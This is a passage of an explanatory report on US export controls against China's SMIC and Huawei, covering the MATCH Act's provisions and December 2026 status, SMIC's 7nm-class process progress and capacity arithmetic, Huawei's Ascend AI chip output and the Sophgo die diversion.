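The bill names SMIC in its opening statement of policy, which has no legal force. Its operative text covers SMIC by referring to section 5949 of an earlier defence law, which from December 2027 bars federal agencies from buying certain products containing chips from SMIC and two Chinese memory makers. This coverage does not depend on the process node, so the bill would apply to SMIC's 28nm plants as well as its 7nm lines and close the gap McCaul described.

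For these facilities, the bill calls for a policy of denial for any item that is, or could be made, subject to the EAR, which is close to the fourth and fifth demands. The words "ever has been" would cover even a factory that Huawei had sold, although the bill does not mention Honor. One clause extends the definition to subsidiaries, joint ventures and research partners, but as introduced it refers to the wrong paragraph, which Congress would need to correct.

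A separate set of controls covers equipment going anywhere in China. It includes all immersion DUV machines, the type that SMIC uses for its finest features, regardless of how precise they are. The timetable gives other governments a chance to act first:

1. **Within 60 days of enactment**, US agencies list the equipment and facilities covered. They start negotiating with supplier countries immediately.
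2. **By day 90**, they brief Congress on which governments have not adopted matching controls.
3. **By day 150**, they either certify that every supplier country has matching controls or give Congress a list of those that don't. For the countries on the list, they must extend US controls to the equipment those countries export.
4. **Once only**, they may extend the deadline by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy secretaries agree and the governments concerned are taking verifiable steps.

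If the introduced text became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. The law would expire after five years.

Servicing may matter as much as new sales, because a sales ban does not affect the machines SMIC already has, which need repairs, spare parts and software updates. The 2022 rules already restricted Americans from supporting advanced Chinese plants, so new limits on servicing would mainly affect foreign engineers. As introduced, the bill required a US licence for servicing at covered facilities, including remote help and training, and required officials to refuse the licence where supplier countries had not adopted matching controls.

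Negotiators later weakened this part. Under the revised text, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. How much that helps SMIC depends on how readily officials give permission. The 150 days for other governments remained, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg.

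### The bill's status in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. The plan to combine them was public by July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

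The effort gained momentum in November from a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China, which was unrelated to Huawei's phone. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve putting all three bills, including the MATCH Act, in the final package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

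Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the measure's chances looked good, though passage was not certain. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep another chip bill out of the same annual package. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected to the MATCH Act, arguing that allies should agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to Al Bayan's *فضيحة إنفيديا تشعل الكونغرس.. 3 قوانين أمريكية لتشديد الخناق على الصين* (2026). ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

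### The seven demands in December 2026

The government had not fully met any of the seven demands. The MATCH Act would meet most of the third, fourth and fifth. However, it contains no blocking sanctions, import ban or criminal charges, and the introduced text does not expressly revoke existing licences.

| Demand of September 2023 | Result | Deciding document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A new sanctions authority, and full blocking sanctions on both companies | Not met | McCaul's 2024 letter, which puts SMIC only on a Treasury list that restricts investment |
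| 2. A ban on importing SMIC chips | Not met | Section 5949, which restricts federal purchases only and is older than the demand |
| 3. Entity listing of all subsidiaries, with an FDPR designation for both companies | Partly met: some SMIC plants designated, with Japan and the Netherlands exempt | BIS rule of 2 December 2024 |
| 4. A policy of denial for Huawei and its spin-offs, including Honor | Not met | BIS rule of August 2020, which still sets a presumption of denial with exceptions |
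| 5. A policy of denial for SMIC on all items | Partly met: a presumption of denial at the most advanced plant | McCaul's 2024 letter |
| 6. Revocation of all existing licences | Partly met: some Huawei licences revoked, and sales to one SMIC plant suspended | Intel's and Qualcomm's notices to investors of May 2024 |
| 7. Criminal charges against executives over the chip | Not met | Commerce and Justice statement of 16 November 2026, which lists no SMIC case |

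## What later chips and production figures say about the export controls

In 2023 Gallagher and McCaul thought the export controls were sound but BIS had enforced them badly. They expected SMIC to fall back if officials refused licences and prosecuted evaders. Raimondo applied a more modest standard when she said there was no evidence of 7nm production "at scale". By that standard, controls work if they leave China with fewer, worse and more expensive chips. A later analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a similar case about AI chips, calling it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close its output gap with Nvidia.

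Others thought the controls were backfiring. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned in May 2023 that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they couldn't buy American ones, and two years later he called the controls a failure. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher, researchers at Carnegie China, had made a related argument before the phone came out, in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022). They expected broad limits on older equipment to hurt American suppliers without doing much to stop Chinese firms from innovating.

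In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chipmakers, asked the government to hold off on new restrictions until it had checked that they were fully coordinated with allies. In October 2025 the Select Committee's investigators blamed differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules for letting China buy advanced tools.

China's government rejects the controls. Its foreign ministry said in September 2023 that containment would only strengthen the country's resolve to become self-reliant. In July 2026 Liu Chang, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the US to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow reported.

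Several of these views could be true at once, since controls can slow a country down and also push it to build its own industry.

### Technical progress since the Mate 60 Pro

After the Kirin 9000S, SMIC developed N+3, a denser version of its 7nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, was made with N+3. It described the process as still "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, which had been in mass production since 2020.

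Six months later, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published its own teardown, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), which compared the Kirin with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that uses some EUV. It put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 at 107.7 million. In a little over two years, SMIC had made its basic circuit blocks 9.5 per cent shorter than in N+2 and placed the gates 9.5 per cent closer together. The same circuit therefore needs about 0.905 × 0.905 = 0.82 of the area, which makes N+3 roughly 22 per cent denser than N+2.

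SMIC needed extra manufacturing steps to achieve the gain. Its finest wires have a pitch of 32.5nm, too small for one round of the thin-wall technique that halves a printed pattern's pitch, so SMIC has to use the technique twice. TSMC's N6 needs only one round. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs like Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20 per cent faster at integer calculations. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, so the manufacturing controls can't explain all of it.

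The best evidence that controls slowed Huawei is that its best phone chip in 2025 was made on a less dense process than the one it used in 2020, when Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for TSMC's 5nm process. This is mainly due to the 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC and the refusal to sell EUV machines to China. It is much weaker evidence of whether the licences that BIS kept granting for SMIC made any difference.

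Huawei says its 2026 flagship chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gains density by stacking two layers of circuits, without a finer process (TechNode, 2026). The review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the die doing most of the computing is made on N+3, and the one holding the cache and input-output circuits is made on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

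IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives Huawei's own figures of 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9050 Pro and 155 million for its predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei seems to count differently from Ahmad and Wagner, who got 113 million for the 9030 Pro's process. The 9050 Pro figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Per square millimetre of silicon, the chip has about 119 million transistors, 23 per cent fewer than its predecessor. So Huawei is using more silicon to get a smaller and more efficient chip, which makes SMIC's capacity and yield more important.

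The stacked chip seems to work. The research firm Bernstein, cited by IT之家, thinks it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three. However, Huawei uses it only in its most expensive models. The Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro have other Kirin chips, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones with flagship Tau* (Chu, 2026). Either low yields or ordinary marketing could explain this.

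The evidence on self-reliance is mixed. Amir (2026), in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, reports Huawei's claim that the new chip contains no American-made components, but SMIC may still have used American machines to make it. In the previous generation of phones, Ahmad and Wagner found current Samsung memory in some units and memory from CXMT, a Chinese company, in others.

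SMIC is also reportedly licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its domestic rival Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Hua Hong should reach several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. As this knowledge spreads, a cutoff aimed at SMIC by name becomes less useful. The controls probably sped up the spread, but it is harder to say that they caused it, because Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014, long before the US put SMIC on the Entity List.

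### Whether SMIC can make these chips at scale

Some arithmetic gives a sense of what "scale" would mean for phones. A standard estimate of the number of chips on a wafer is:

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For the 107 mm² Kirin 9000S on a 300mm wafer, this gives 660.6 − 64.4, or about 596 chips. If half of them work, making chips for ten million phones a year takes about 33,600 wafers, or 2,800 a month. The table repeats the calculation for the later chips and for other yields.

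| Chip | Dies per wafer | Wafers a month at 30% yield | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S (107 mm²) | 596 | 4,700 | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro (about 140 mm²) | 449 | 6,200 | 3,700 | 2,700 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (two dies of 121 mm²) | 525 | 10,600 | 6,300 | 4,500 |

All the rows assume ten million phones a year. The last row also assumes that SMIC tests the dies before bonding them and loses none in the bonding, which is optimistic.

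Public estimates of SMIC's yield are of poor quality. The CSIS figure of about 50 per cent dates from 2023 and applies to N+2. *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, an industry report reposted on the SemiWiki forum, gives an expected yield of about 30 per cent for a planned 5nm process and a price 50 per cent above TSMC's. The evidence is thin, but 30 per cent is a reasonable low estimate for a new process with more steps.

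Estimates of China's advanced chip manufacturing differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called the estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources as putting all of China's output of such chips below 20,000 wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may be because Nikkei's figure is for wafers produced, while SemiAnalysis estimated what the plants could produce.

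Either estimate is well above what ten million phones a year would require. But the market research firm Canalys estimated that Huawei shipped about 46 million phones in China in 2024. If every one had used a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S, SMIC would have needed about 13,000 wafers a month at a 50 per cent yield, or 21,000 at 30 per cent. The higher figure exceeds what Nikkei's sources thought all of China was making. Some of those phones used other chips, so the real requirement was lower.

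SMIC was therefore producing phone chips at scale by 2025, by any ordinary definition. These figures do not show that Raimondo was wrong in September 2023, when the phone was three weeks old.

High costs have not kept Huawei out of the phone market. If a wafer costs $10,000, the figure CSIS used, and 30 per cent of the chips on it work, each working Kirin 9030 Pro would cost about $74. N+3 wafers probably cost more, but even at double that price each chip would cost about $150. Huawei can absorb that in a flagship phone such as the Mate 90 Pro Max, which sells for 9,499 yuan, well over $1,000.

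### AI chips from the same factories

AI processors need much larger dies, so low yields hurt them far more. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. For the Ascend 950 in 2026, Huawei kept two dies but shrank them to about 400 mm² each, probably to improve the yield, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

If defects are scattered randomly across a wafer, the share of chips without defects falls exponentially as chip area increases. A process that makes half of its 107 mm² chips without defects would do so for about 7 per cent of 400 mm² chips and 1 per cent of 665 mm² chips. The real losses are smaller, because designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and SMIC's process has probably improved since 2023.

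Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, including about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At a hypothetical yield of 30 per cent, the dies for the 950s would take about 4,100 wafers a month. Huawei would have to give up some phone production to make AI chips, or the reverse, if Nikkei's capacity figure is right, but would have ample capacity for both if SemiAnalysis is right.

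The main shortage is in memory. AI processors normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the US restricted sales to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's Huawei Ascend processors will use Chinese-made HBM, and half of the year's total will use slower memory.

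Nvidia has a very large lead over Huawei in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is under 4 per cent, or at most 6 per cent at the top of the uncertainty range. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its share could stay around 1 per cent until 2028.

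The Council on Foreign Relations analysis goes further and states that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That looks too strong, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total lead in 2026 is only about 25-fold. The claim is closer to true if Huawei has to rely on domestic memory alone.

Individual data centres also show the gap. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s by August 2026 and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The site has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Comparing two sites can't show how much capacity each country has in total, but the result is in line with the production figures.

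Chinese companies can still do useful work with these chips. The AI lab DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But running a finished model is easier than training one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

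### The Sophgo dies

Many of the Ascend chips from this period contain processors made by TSMC rather than SMIC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that ended up at Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

That March, CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. An Ascend 910C uses two, so the stock would be enough for about a million processors, more than the 800,000 Ascends of all kinds that Huawei made in 2025. Rising Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that SMIC was overcoming the controls. Horinger is weak evidence for the same reason, because Epoch AI thinks it runs on 910Bs and 910Cs. The Ascend 950 will be a better test of SMIC, since Huawei has to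 rely much more on SMIC for that chip's dies.

This case is the best support for Gallagher and McCaul's complaint about enforcement. The Huawei rule already required a licence for chips that TSMC made for Huawei, but a middleman, Sophgo, got around it. More checks on TSMC's customers might have helped, but a ban on American exports to Huawei and SMIC would not have, because TSMC is Taiwanese and Sophgo was not yet on any list.

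### What a US-only cutoff in 2023 could have stopped

SMIC's factories also depend on foreign equipment, which China kept buying. The Select Committee's 2025 investigation found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five leading chip equipment makers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. This spending, most of it legal, was 66 per cent higher than in 2022 and made up 39 per cent of the five companies' sales.

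SMIC reported capital spending of about $7.3 billion in 2024, including buildings, so its purchases could have made up at most about a fifth of the $38 billion. Cutting off SMIC and Huawei would have left most of the trade in place, including sales to plants that could later help the two companies.

A ban on US exports would also have come too late to stop the Kirin 9000S, since SMIC already had the machines to make it. The October 2022 rules already covered SMIC's advanced plants, so the ban would mainly have stopped new American tools, parts and services from reaching its older ones. This would have mattered if McCaul was right that the company could move wafers or equipment between buildings.

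SMIC could have kept buying from ASML and Tokyo Electron, within the limits set by their governments. The Netherlands began licensing ASML's better DUV machines only in September 2023, and ASML could still deliver some to China until the end of that year. No American company makes a substitute, so the US could have blocked those sales only by extending its rules to foreign suppliers or by persuading the Dutch to act sooner. The FDPR designation and sanctions that the ten signers wanted might have extended US rules to those suppliers, but Gallagher's original call would not have.

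American toolmakers would have borne much of the cost of a total ban. Lam Research warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue then rose from 27 per cent in its 2023 financial year to 37 per cent in 2024, as Chinese firms bought equipment for older chips that the rules still allowed. So the 2022 controls cost these companies less than they feared, at least at first. Ending all exports to SMIC would have removed some of the sales that offset their losses, and Japanese companies could have taken part of them.

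American firms are strong in etching, thin-film deposition and wafer inspection. If SMIC had lost every legal source of American parts in 2023, yields on its 7nm line might have fallen within months. SMIC might equally have relied on stockpiles and third-party dealers until Japanese and Chinese suppliers could fill the gaps. The outcome would have depended on how many spare parts SMIC had in stock and how quickly its machines wear out, and SMIC has published neither figure.
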